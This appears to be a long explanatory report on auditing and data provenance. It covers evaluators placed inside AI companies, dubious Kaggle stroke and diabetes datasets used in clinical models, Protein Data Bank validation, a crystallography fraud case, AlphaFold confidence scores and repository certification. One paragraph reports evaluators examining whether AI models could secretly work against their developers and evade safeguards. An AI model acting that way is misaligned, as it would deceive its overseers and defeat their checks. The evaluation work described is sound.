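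Another option is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. The California report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors would not have to please a company to win its business. This would work best with many qualified auditors, but there are few. The state could also collect a fee from every developer and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the auditee only at AAL-3 and above. For lower levels they propose weaker protections, including disclosure of payments and, at AAL-2, limits on how much an auditor depends on any one client. The California report proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service.

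Developers have shown the most interest in placing evaluators inside their companies. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from different stages of training, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

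These groups have much deeper access than most evaluators had a year earlier, and they could find a problem before a model is released. But each group is examining only part of OpenAI, and the arrangement is voluntary. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Working closely with a company's staff for months can make evaluators better informed but also more sympathetic, as the supplier audits in *Outsider Oversight* suggest.

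Evaluators placed inside a company may find something dangerous but have no power to make the company fix it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab and once worked on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast). California's proposed shutdown power would be one such tool, but only for the most extreme cases. For less urgent problems, evaluators would need a regulator that could delay a release or order a repair. Bogen also warns that companies could capture the audit system or use it to keep out smaller competitors, which may struggle to afford audits costing $1 million or more.

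## Medical prediction models built on datasets of unknown origin

Researchers built more than 100 clinical prediction models from two medical datasets on Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete in machine learning. These models estimate how likely a person is to have or develop a disease, and a few may have reached patients. Outside evaluators of frontier AI often struggle to get access to what they want to examine. Anyone could download and inspect these datasets, but nobody had a duty to find out where they came from.

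### Two datasets and nine questions

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for health data for his thesis when he found many datasets on Kaggle with no account of their origin. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They chose these because both were large, lacked clear provenance and had appeared in many peer-reviewed papers. The study therefore doesn't show how common such data are, on Kaggle or elsewhere, which Gibson is now investigating.

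The stroke dataset has records for just over 5,000 people, including their age, blood glucose, smoking status and whether they had a stroke. The diabetes dataset has 100,000 records. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian summary of reporting by the journal Nature, the Spanish data scientist who uploaded the stroke dataset said it came from a confidential source. The Indian data engineer who uploaded the diabetes dataset declined to name a source, citing privacy rules. Such rules can justify withholding patients' names, but an uploader could usually still give the country, the years of collection and the body that approved the collection.

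Gibson and colleagues compared the datasets' documentation with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, updated a 2015 checklist to cover machine learning. The provenance questions include who collected the data, when and where, how they selected patients and whether they had ethical approval, according to ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026). The datasets scored zero out of nine, according to Gibson's university, QUT (2026).

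This was in effect a third-party audit, with full access to the data and a public standard, though Gary Collins helped write both the standard and the study. A researcher who used the data could not have answered these questions from the documentation, but the uploaders didn't necessarily break a rule, because TRIPOD+AI is meant for researchers who publish models.

### Signs that the data may not be real

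The 100,000 people in the diabetes dataset have only 18 different blood glucose values between them, far fewer than real measurements would produce. The datasets also contain thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real studies usually have more gaps, because patients miss appointments, drop out or refuse to answer questions. The stroke data do have some gaps, since smoking status can be recorded as "Unknown".

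Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, suspects that someone fabricated the data. Alternatively, someone might have rounded real glucose readings into a few groups, which would also have made some records identical by coincidence. Or a programmer might have generated the records for teaching and never labelled them as synthetic. The oddities are good reasons for suspicion, but nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing where the data came from. The data are unsuitable for medical research in any case.

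### Where the models went

The published study and later reports give these totals:

| What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Prediction model studies that used either dataset | 125 |
| Review articles that cited the models | 86 |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Further models built into computer or phone tools | 11 |
| Models cited in a medical device patent | 1 |
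| Papers retracted by July 2026 | 7 |

The preprint, which the team posted in February 2026 before peer review, gave a total of 124 papers. The totals most likely differ because one paper used both datasets. ERR Novaator's account of the preprint mentions 104 stroke models and 21 diabetes models, which add up to 125. At least one paper did use both datasets, according to a June 2026 retraction notice quoted by Smut Clyde (2026) in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, a blog post about dubious machine learning papers. Alternatively, the team may have found another paper during revision.

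Many researchers presented their models as more than programming exercises, making practical recommendations in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Two of the 11 tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when that article appeared. The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California.

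The evidence of clinical use is weaker. Retraction Watch describes one paper whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another whose authors claimed theirs had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were introducing theirs at a local heart clinic. Press accounts of the preprint mention hospitals in Indonesia and Spain. Researchers sometimes exaggerate how widely people use their work, so these statements need checking too. Exame's *Modelos de IA para doenças podem ter sido treinados com dados incertos* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis caused by the models.

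### From an upload to a clinic

Many people who encountered the stroke dataset could have asked where it came from. The examples below come from different stages of its spread and don't form a single chain of citations.

Kaggle had the first chance to ask where the data came from, but it leaves uploaders to describe their own data. Other repositories could have asked when people uploaded copies. A copy of the *Stroke Prediction Dataset* on IEEE DataPort still has the note "(Confidential Source) - Use only for educational purposes". In January 2026, a file with the same list of attributes appeared on Mendeley Data as *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), with a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easy to cite. Merging datasets makes their origin even harder to trace. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle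 datasets, one of them on stroke, into 143,960 "patient records".

The data then passed to researchers, and their papers went to editors and peer reviewers. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, published in PLOS One, links to the Kaggle page and describes the dataset's columns. An editor or reviewer who followed the link could have asked who the patients were. Some other researchers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett says most of them were "clearly lying", since they named different sources for the same file.

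Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. One researcher defended his paper by citing 25 other articles that used the same dataset. His defence shows how each published paper can make a dataset look more acceptable to the next researcher. The journal Scientific Reports retracted his paper in April 2026 because he and his co-authors couldn't account for the data's origin or accuracy.

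Reviewers of the literature could also have asked where the data came from. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review from 2024, counts ten articles with data from Kaggle, three with electronic health records and two with data from disease registries. Kaggle is the website where the researchers downloaded their data, so naming it doesn't tell readers where the patients were treated. Barnett says that review articles have "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers go back to the original studies.

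*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* classifies the data behind 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Seventy used public benchmark datasets, including 60 that relied on the same 400 cases. The models in those 70 studies could only classify a patient's current condition, not predict future disease.

Finally, a hospital or doctor decides whether to use the model. Graham Walker, whose company builds tools for clinical decisions, wrote of the whole process on LinkedIn, "Each layer assumed the previous one had done the work. Nobody did." Gibson points out that family doctors may not have time to investigate a model. Hospitals are better placed to do so. Soumyadeep Bhaumik of the George Institute for Global Health recommends that institutions require developers to prove where their data came from.

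### Why good test scores do not help

A good test score does not show that data of unknown origin is reliable, because researchers typically train a model on most of a dataset's records and test it on the rest. If someone invented the records, the model is both trained and tested on invented data.

Suppose a programmer generates 5,000 imaginary patients. The program gives a stroke to 30% of those over 65 with high blood glucose, and to 2% of everyone else. A model trained on 4,000 of these records could learn the rule and do well on the other 1,000. Its score would measure how well it had learned the programmer's rule, not how well it could predict strokes in real people. Duplicate records can raise the score further, because the model may have trained on some of the test records and their answers.

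Researchers often report a score called the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the disease above a random patient who doesn't. They commonly call a model good or excellent if its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. White, Parsons and colleagues warn in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* that these thresholds may become targets. A researcher who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a dataset with simple, regular patterns, and invented data can easily have them.

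Real data can also mislead if nobody knows how they were collected. In 16 of 62 studies of COVID-19 models described by IEEE Spectrum, researchers used images of children's lungs as the healthy examples and adults' lungs as the infected ones. The models could get good results by telling children from adults. A record of each patient's age and hospital would have exposed the mistake.

The stroke dataset has a similar problem with timing. Its outcome column contains a 1 "if the patient had a stroke" but no date, and the date cannot be calculated from the rest of the file. If the strokes came before the glucose measurements, a model trained on these data may be detecting the consequences of past strokes when its users think it is predicting future ones.

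Researchers could test such a model on well-documented patients elsewhere. Good results would be real evidence, but that evidence would come from the new patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that one such test isn't enough, because patients and measurement methods differ from place to place and change over time. Doctors therefore need to know how closely the people in a model's original dataset resemble their own patients, and they can't judge this if nobody knows who those people were.

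### The autism photographs

A dataset of children's faces caused a similar problem and involved a more obvious ethical breach. In 2019 a retired engineer collected 2,940 photographs of children from the internet, labelled half of them autistic and uploaded the collection to Kaggle, according to Smut Clyde. Dominy (2026) reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that the engineer took images from websites related to autism and wanted to train a model to detect the condition. Nobody had verified the labels against medical diagnoses, and the families had not consented.

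Collecting pictures from websites can be acceptable. Buolamwini and Gebru did so for their audit of face classifiers, using pictures with suitable licences and documented labels. But nobody can check a label such as "autistic" by looking at a photograph.

A peer reviewer noticed the problem only when a paper was close to publication. By December 2025 more than 90 papers and preprints had used some version of the images. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that month that Springer Nature had retracted or removed nearly 40 publications. PLOS One removed two more. In April 2026 the journal Heliyon attached a warning to another paper, whose authors said they had not known about the concerns.

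Publishers have retracted a much smaller share of the stroke and diabetes papers, seven out of 125. Their investigations began later, and missing consent for photographs of children is easier to establish than fabrication in a table of numbers.

Kaggle took the original images down, but the engineer moved them to Google Drive, and other people uploaded copies to Kaggle and Mendeley. One copy had grown to 3,374 images before it also came down. Removing a dataset from one website therefore does little once people have downloaded it.

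### Provenance rules and their costs

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review from 2020, had already found that several studies used data from Kaggle or the code-sharing website GitHub, often without giving a clear version or date of access. The reviewers could not tell how much the studies' data overlapped.

Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require information about provenance, and they want Kaggle to remove the two datasets. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the datasets don't violate the platform's terms. The spokesperson said that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on Kaggle, but that its datasets are for testing and developing software, not for use as primary evidence in medicine. Kaggle told Gibson it was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

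Kaggle could keep the data online but require uploaders of health data to state whether the records came from patients, a program or an unknown source, and show the answer beside the download button. This would take honest uploaders a few minutes. Dishonest ones could lie, but, as with Horizon's fault records, a specific false statement is easier to expose than a missing one. Kaggle could also stop rewarding undocumented uploads. It gives users rankings and badges for popular datasets, and Barnett thinks people may put these awards on their CVs.

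Checking the answers would cost much more. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding them to its database. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, so it couldn't check them all as thoroughly, but it could start with health datasets that many people download. Some scientific archives check every record by machine, but that works best when experts have agreed on what a valid record looks like.

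Journals have less to do, because they need to check only the data behind the papers they receive. They could put the TRIPOD+AI provenance questions on the submission form and refuse to send a paper for review without answers. Bhaumik wants journals to reject such papers automatically. Checking at submission would take much less work than investigating papers after publication, when a publisher must also give researchers time to respond. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI together published 31 of the flagged papers, so a consistent rule at a few large publishers would address a good part of the problem.

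A cruder rule could harm careful researchers. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge of formulaic papers that use open health data, often with misleading or implausible findings. Publishers have responded by discouraging submissions that use such data. This saves editors' time, but it shuts out people who use well-documented public data because they can't afford to collect their own.

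Felix Ritchie, who studies data governance at the University of the West of England, wants a register of validated, ethical datasets. In one version that Dominy outlines, medical experts would collect the data, an outside service would validate them, and journals would require a certificate before considering a paper. A journal could then check a dataset's status in seconds. But someone would have to pay for the validation, and researchers with small datasets or little money might never get a certificate. Dominy's version also uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to protect the stored data. The blockchain could show that nobody had changed the data since they entered the register, but not that they were true when they entered it. Some scientific repositories already hold certificates, but these don't validate each dataset.

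### The case for keeping data open

Elizabeth Green, a colleague of Ritchie's, doubts that restricting access to data is the solution. She cites DermAtlas, an open database of skin conditions that helps doctors recognise very rare diseases. Datasets of uncertain origin also have legitimate uses. M. Karpagam, an Indian computer engineer who worked on one of the flagged models, said developers often use public data to test their methods and that her team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions.

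That is a reasonable defence when researchers make the limits clear. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the researchers state that they can't confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and they use the data only to compare methods. Such a disclosure takes almost no effort, but it also has to affect the conclusions. In one of the papers Gibson and colleagues examined, the researchers acknowledged that the data's origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

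Restricting access would not stop false claims about data either. Smut Clyde describes a 2022 paper that reported using eye scans from a 2015 Kaggle competition, although only registered competitors could get those images. The paper's sample pictures matched ones from a 2012 Saudi study, which the journal credited in a later correction. With open data, outsiders can at least check the records themselves. Gibson and Barnett found 18 glucose values among 100,000 people by downloading the file and counting them, without needing a hospital's permission or a company's cooperation.

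## Protein databases: checking every record by machine

Kaggle relied on the people who uploaded the stroke and diabetes data to describe it. By contrast, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a worldwide archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, requires depositors to supply experimental data with each structure. Software checks both, and the archive publishes the results. The PDB opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*.

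### What an entry claims

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. An entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) gives the position of each atom the researchers could place. In March 2017, 89% of the entries came from X-ray crystallography (Gore, Sanz García and colleagues, 2017, *Validation of Structures in the Protein Data Bank*). In this method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and direct X-rays at it, and the crystal scatters them into a pattern of spots. The researchers use this pattern to map where the electrons are, then build a model of the atoms that fits the map.

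The coordinates are therefore an interpretation, an arrangement of atoms proposed to explain what the researchers measured in this crystal. The protein may not always have the same shape in a living cell.

### How the archive checks an entry

The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), a consortium of organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan, runs the archive. A depositor uploads the coordinates and experimental data, and software produces a preliminary report, which the depositor must accept before continuing. Specialists called biocurators then check details such as the protein's sequence and the chemical description of any small molecules attached to it. The software runs again and produces an official report, which the depositor can send to a journal with the manuscript. The archive releases this report along with the structure.

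The software makes three kinds of check:

- **The model alone.** It looks for atoms that are too close together, unusual bond lengths and angles, and twists in the protein chain that rarely occur in well-determined structures.
- **The data alone.** It looks for faulty measurements and defects in the crystal, such as two crystals that have grown into each other.
- **The fit between them.** It calculates how well the model accounts for the data, both overall and for each amino acid.

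A summary near the start of the report shows the main results as percentiles. A structure at the 80th percentile for atomic clashes does better than about 80% of the archive. A second marker compares an X-ray structure with others of similar resolution, the fineness of detail in the data. A low-resolution structure might be at the 20th percentile overall but the 70th among structures of similar resolution. A journal's reviewer would care about the second figure, because it shows whether the researchers did well with the data they had, while someone designing a drug needs the first. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank*, the expert report that recommended this format, says people should be able to use the scores without understanding every test behind them.

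Like New York's bias audits, these reports have no general pass mark. The archive has a better reason for this than the city does, because an unusual result may be correct. One amino acid in the protein annexin always fails the test for unusual twists, but its twist is real and helps the protein hold calcium.

### The R-factor and R-free

The usual measure of overall fit is the R-factor. Each spot in the X-ray pattern gives a measured amplitude, which reflects how strongly the crystal scattered X-rays in that direction. A computer can also calculate the amplitude that the model predicts. The R-factor adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and divides by the sum of the measured amplitudes:

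R = Σ |F(measured) − F(predicted)| / Σ F(measured)

A perfect fit would give an R of zero. But researchers adjust the model to bring R down, so a low value may only mean that they overfitted it, adjusting it so much that it fits the random errors in the measurements. In 1992 the crystallographer Axel Brünger introduced a safeguard called R-free. Researchers set aside some of the measurements, typically 5 to 10%, and never use them for fitting. R-free is R calculated from those measurements alone.

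Suppose there are only six measurements, and the researchers fit two rival models to the first four:

| Measurement | Measured amplitude | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fitted) | 100 | 82 | 110 |
| 2 (fitted) | 80 | 94 | 70 |
| 3 (fitted) | 60 | 74 | 70 |
| 4 (fitted) | 160 | 126 | 150 |
| 5 (held back) | 120 | 92 | 78 |
| 6 (held back) | 80 | 98 | 118 |

For model A, the differences on the fitted measurements add up to 80 and the measured amplitudes add up to 400, so R is 0.20. Model B's differences add up to only 40, so its R is 0.10, which looks twice as good. The held-back measurements add up to 200. On these, the differences add up to 46 for model A and 80 for model B, so R-free is 0.23 for model A and 0.40 for model B. Model B's R-free is 0.30 higher than its R, which shows that it mostly matches the numbers the researchers fitted it to. Model A is the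 better guide to the protein.

Some gap is normal. *Deformable complex network for refining low-resolution X-ray structures* reports an average gap of 0.058 with the best of three fitting methods in tests on 16 low-resolution structures. A very small gap can also be a warning that someone may have used the held-back measurements for fitting. *PDB_REDO*, which describes a system for rebuilding archived structures with newer methods, treats R-free as biased in that case.

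The archive recalculates R and R-free instead of relying on the depositor's figures. This resembles the back-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial, except that the archive repeats the calculation on the depositor's own data instead of taking new measurements. Invented data may therefore pass the check.

### The Alabama structures

In 2006 Nature published three structures of C3b, a protein of the immune system, from different laboratories. One of them, PDB entry 2HR0, came from H.M. Krishna Murthy's laboratory at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Bert Janssen, a crystallographer at Utrecht University who had worked on one of the other two, noticed that the molecules in 2HR0 formed layers with wide gaps between them and nothing to hold the layers together, which should be impossible in a crystal. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for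 fraud* (2016), Janssen and his supervisor, Piet Gros, asked Brünger and another leading crystallographer, Randy Read, to examine the structure, and both thought it looked fake.

The four crystallographers repeated the calculations and found that the coordinates, the deposited data and the published statistics agreed. But real protein crystals contain disordered water between the molecules, which affects the X-ray pattern in a recognisable way. The data for 2HR0 lacked this effect, as if the molecules were in a vacuum. The difference between R and R-free was also suspiciously small. Anyone could have found the gaps from the coordinates, but detecting the missing water required the deposited data. Murthy and three co-authors stood by the structure in 2007 and suggested that fragments of another protein filled the gaps.

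The Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in health research funded by the US government, eventually found that Murthy had falsified or fabricated 11 structures reported in nine papers and 12 PDB entries. It also found that he had falsified or fabricated the X-ray data for six of them. Murthy admitted errors but said they were honest and common in the field. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Amended Recommended Decision* (2018), the administrative law judge Steven Kessel rejected this defence. Eight of the 11 structures had atoms in physically impossible positions, often with more than one atom in the same place. The X-ray data matched these positions, which data from a real experiment could not have done.

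The archive had noticed some of the problems at the time. Kessel found that it had more than once flagged errors such as atomic clashes and invited Murthy to correct them, but he ignored the warnings and deposited the models anyway. The archive ran, in Kessel's words, on an "honor system". Its checks had detected a fault, but nobody had to act on the result, a problem that many AI auditors also reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?*

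Removing the entries took more than 11 years from the first complaint:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | Janssen's group sends its criticism to Nature and its concerns to the university |
| December 2009 | The university seeks the removal of 12 entries, and the archive removes the first |
| February 2010 | The archive removes three more after journals retract the papers |
| January 2016 | Nature retracts the C3b paper, and the archive removes 2HR0 |
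| April 2018 | The Office of Research Integrity publishes its finding and asks for the removal of the other seven |
| May 2018 | The archive removes them |

The delay resulted largely from the archive's rules. If the author does not withdraw an entry, wwPDB removes it only after a journal retracts the paper or a government agency publishes a formal report. Nature took six years to act on the university's findings. According to UAMS, an Arkansas medical university, the federal case would have ended sooner if Murthy had not appealed. Meanwhile, other researchers had cited the falsified papers at least 622 times.

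The archive's caution protects depositors from false accusations, but a visible warning would have protected users while the case continued. The journal PNAS attached such a warning to two of Murthy's papers in April 2010. The Cambridge Structural Database, which holds structures of smaller molecules, also flags structures suspected of coming from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or poor papers. *Crystallography Databases Hunt for Fraudulent Structures* (Singh Chawla, 2023) reports that the database flagged 992 structures but had formally retracted only 209 by April 2023. Many of the others came from predatory journals, which often have no interest in retracting papers.

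### How the checks became compulsory

Crystallographers began to realise in the late 1980s that some published structures were seriously wrong, according to *Community recommendations on cryoEM data archiving and validation*. They developed better tests, but for years using the tests and depositing data were both voluntary. Gore and colleagues quote a study from around 2002 which found that crystallographers with worse R-free values were less likely to deposit their data. Voluntary disclosure therefore left out many of the structures that most needed checking.

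In 2008 the archive made the deposit of X-ray data compulsory, starting in February, and began convening groups of experts to decide what its software should test. According to *Implementing an X-ray validation pipeline for the Protein Data Bank*, its earlier checks were limited and covered things like bond lengths and unusual twists in the chain. The new software was running at all of the archive's sites by August 2013, according to *PDBe*. *The RCSB protein data bank* dates the first public reports to early 2014 for X-ray structures and May 2016 for all other entries. By 2017 several publishers and journals, including Nature's publisher and eLife, required authors to submit the official report with their manuscripts, while Cell only recommended it.

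Requiring researchers to deposit their data would not have stopped Murthy, who deposited fabricated data for six structures. The archive still requires only processed measurements and encourages researchers to deposit the original X-ray images elsewhere, though convincing images would probably be harder to fake than a table of amplitudes. In the Alabama case, Murthy could not give the university's experts enough material to determine the source of the errors, according to The Scientist's *Crystallographer faked data*.

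The quality of X-ray structures has improved. In 2016 only 25 new ones, or 0.2%, had unusual twists at more than 5% of their amino acids. But the improvement began around 2005, before the data rule and the new reports, so better modelling software probably explains some of it. Gore and colleagues found no improvement over the same period in the geometry of structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, a different experimental method, or of small molecules attached to proteins.

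Individual corrections are clearer evidence that deposited data help. *The science is in the data* describes a 2015 Nature paper that reported a crystal of two different proteins bound together. The proposed structure fitted the data exceptionally poorly. Two outside researchers, who knew that one of the proteins tends to pair with itself, downloaded the data and found that two copies of that protein fitted much better. The original team corrected its paper. The critics needed neither permission nor a suspicion of fraud, which matters because honest mistakes can be just as serious. In another case, researchers retracted five papers because their structures of two transport proteins were incorrect. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, examined the faulty methods behind some of those structures.

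### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, an AI system developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. Its public database holds more than 200 million predictions, several hundred times as many structures as the PDB. These entries have no experimental data of their own, so there is no R-factor to calculate. Instead, AlphaFold itself assigns each amino acid a confidence score between 0 and 100, called pLDDT.

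The score estimates how well a prediction would do in a test against an experimental structure. The test takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure, counts how often the prediction gets the distance between them right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), and averages the four results. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that part of AlphaFold learned to estimate this average during training by comparing predictions with known structures. It makes the same estimate for a protein that has no experimental structure.

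AlphaFold's predictions and confidence scores come from the same system, trained on the same archive, so they can go wrong together even though nobody designed the scores to make the predictions look good. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that the scores were well calibrated on 10,215 protein chains that AlphaFold's makers had held back. The makers ran this test themselves, so in auditing terms it is first-party evidence.

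Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, provide an outside test. They compared predictions with experimental structures in the PDB and measured how far each amino acid was from its experimental position:

| Confidence score | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
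| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Higher scores go with smaller errors, but even in the top group, one amino acid in ten was more than 2 Å off, which is longer than a typical bond between two carbon atoms. Two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms had a median difference of only 0.3 Å.

The experimental structures might themselves be wrong, so the researchers also compared 102 predictions with electron maps they had made without using the deposited models. They looked at side chains, the parts that stick out from the protein's backbone, in regions with moderate to high confidence. About 20% of these side chains differed from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of experimental structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold had helped produce the maps, so any resulting bias would probably have favoured its predictions.

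The predictions are still useful despite these errors. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold models were good enough starting points for solving 208 of 215 difficult crystal structures. An error of 1 Å may hardly matter to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it can matter a great deal to a chemist who wants a molecule to fit a pocket in the protein.

More recently, *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) described two implausible shapes that often have scores above 70: very long helices of 100 to 300 amino acids, and coils made of stacked strands. Sarti and Cazals developed a second score, based on how closely the amino acids pack together, to catch such cases. They could not calculate its accuracy because nobody has a complete and reliable list of AlphaFold's mistakes.

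The score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identifies regions that score below 70 but look like normal protein, and at least some seem to be mostly correct. The researchers found very few experiments in the PDB that could confirm this, because proteins that behave well in the laboratory tend to have high scores.

Every test of the scores relies mainly on proteins that experimenters have managed to study, but people most need predictions for the others. *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* examines proteins that have no experimental structures, so the researchers could only compare three prediction programs with one another. They found that confidence was higher when the programs agreed. That is mildly reassuring, but programs that learned from the same kinds of structures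 could make the same mistake.

### Labels that software copies

Sequence databases list the order of the amino acids in each protein, usually with a label for what the protein does. Nobody has tested most of these proteins in a laboratory, so software supplies the labels, often by finding a similar protein and copying its label.

Suppose a laboratory shows that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. Software finds that protein B resembles A and gives it the same label, although B acts on a different sugar. Later the software finds that protein C resembles B and copies the label again. Three records now seem to support one another, but they all rest on one experiment. Correcting B would leave C wrong unless the database had recorded where C's label came from.

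Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how common wrong labels were in four databases, using 37 well-studied families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Swiss-Prot, whose entries human curators review, had error rates close to zero for most families. The other three, which relied much more on software, had average error rates ranging from 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes, according to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*. Most of the wrong labels were too specific. For example, a label might name the exact chemical an enzyme acts on when the evidence showed only the general type of reaction it carries out.

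The entries dated from 2005, and better-studied families may have better labels. A later study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, reports laboratory tests on 122 representative sequences from one little-studied class of enzymes. Many did not have the activity on their labels. The researchers inferred from these results and the similarities between sequences that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled. The experiments are stronger evidence than a computer comparison, but they cover a single class, so 78% is not an estimate for databases in general.

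Software can also make the same mistake many times by misreading an incomplete record. Biologists classify enzymes with a four-part number, and leave the end blank if they don't know the exact reaction. *ENZYMAP* describes how the KEGG database matched some genes to reactions that had the same incomplete number. Of 135 such genes from the bacterium *E. coli*, 58 had wrong assignments.

These labels would pass a check of each record's format. PDB entries are easier to check because each one comes with its own experimental data, whereas any evidence for a copied label is in another record.

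### What checks on single records miss

Even the PDB's checks can miss a problem that appears only when someone compares entries. *Duplicate entries in the Protein Data Bank* describes two entries for a carp protein that have identical atomic positions but different experiment dates. One of them also gives an X-ray wavelength that the equipment could not have produced. Checks on records also do not establish whether the organisation behind an archive is well run, which is a matter for certification.

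Users can also misread a sound report. Gore and colleagues warn that good overall scores may hide a local problem. The software flagged a poor fit for 34% of the small molecules it could score in entries released before 2017. A chemist designing a drug may care only about the small molecule and the pocket around it, so a high percentile for the whole protein could give false confidence. *AI-based protein models enhance the accuracy of experimentally determined protein crystal structures* notes that researchers without training in structural biology find it hard to spot such errors, even though the data are public.

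A correct entry can still mislead someone who infers more from it than it supports. A protein can change shape with temperature or when another molecule binds to it, and a crystal structure usually shows only its main shape under one set of conditions. AlphaFold's predictions come in the same file format as experimental structures, so a user can easily mistake a prediction for an observation. The predictions also leave out bound molecules that may alter the protein's shape.

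*Structural biology data archiving* recommends looking for evidence that wasn't used to build the model. For instance, if a structure suggests that an enzyme needs a particular amino acid to work, a laboratory can replace that amino acid and see whether the enzyme still functions.

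## Certifying data repositories

The Protein Data Bank's software can test whether a structure fits its data, but not whether the organisation that keeps the archive has working backups, enough staff or a plan in case its funding stops. A good dataset can disappear because the team maintaining it lost its grant, and a well-run repository can preserve fabricated data for decades.

Repositories usually answer such questions by seeking certification. The most common certificate is CoreTrustSeal, awarded by a Dutch non-profit foundation of the same name.

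### What CoreTrustSeal requires

Applicants respond to 16 requirements in three groups:

| Group | Subjects | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational infrastructure (R01–R06) | Mission, rights, continuity of service, law and ethics, governance and resources, expertise | A mission statement approved by the governing board |
| Digital object management (R07–R13) | Provenance, deposit, preservation, quality assurance, workflows, discovery, reuse | A log of who changed a record and when |
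| Technology and security (R14–R16) | Storage, technical infrastructure, security | Regular checks that stored files have not changed |

CoreTrustSeal makes all 16 requirements mandatory and gives them equal weight. Applicants must also describe their "designated community", the people they mainly serve, including what those people know and which software they use. A repository needs this description to judge whether those people can understand a dataset.

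CoreTrustSeal (2025) published the current version in November 2025, and it applies from 2026 to 2028. Most of the changes are minor. The biggest, according to DANS's *CoreTrustSeal requirements updated following community feedback* (2025), is a new scale for how much care a repository takes of its data. CoreTrustSeal's *Curation & Preservation Levels* (2024) defines four levels:

- Level Z: the repository stores files and hands them out exactly as it received them.
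- Level D: it checks deposits against set criteria, such as file format, and may reject those that fail.
- Level C: it corrects or improves the data or their description when they arrive.
- Level A: it takes long-term responsibility for keeping the data usable, for instance by converting files when the software that opens them becomes obsolete.

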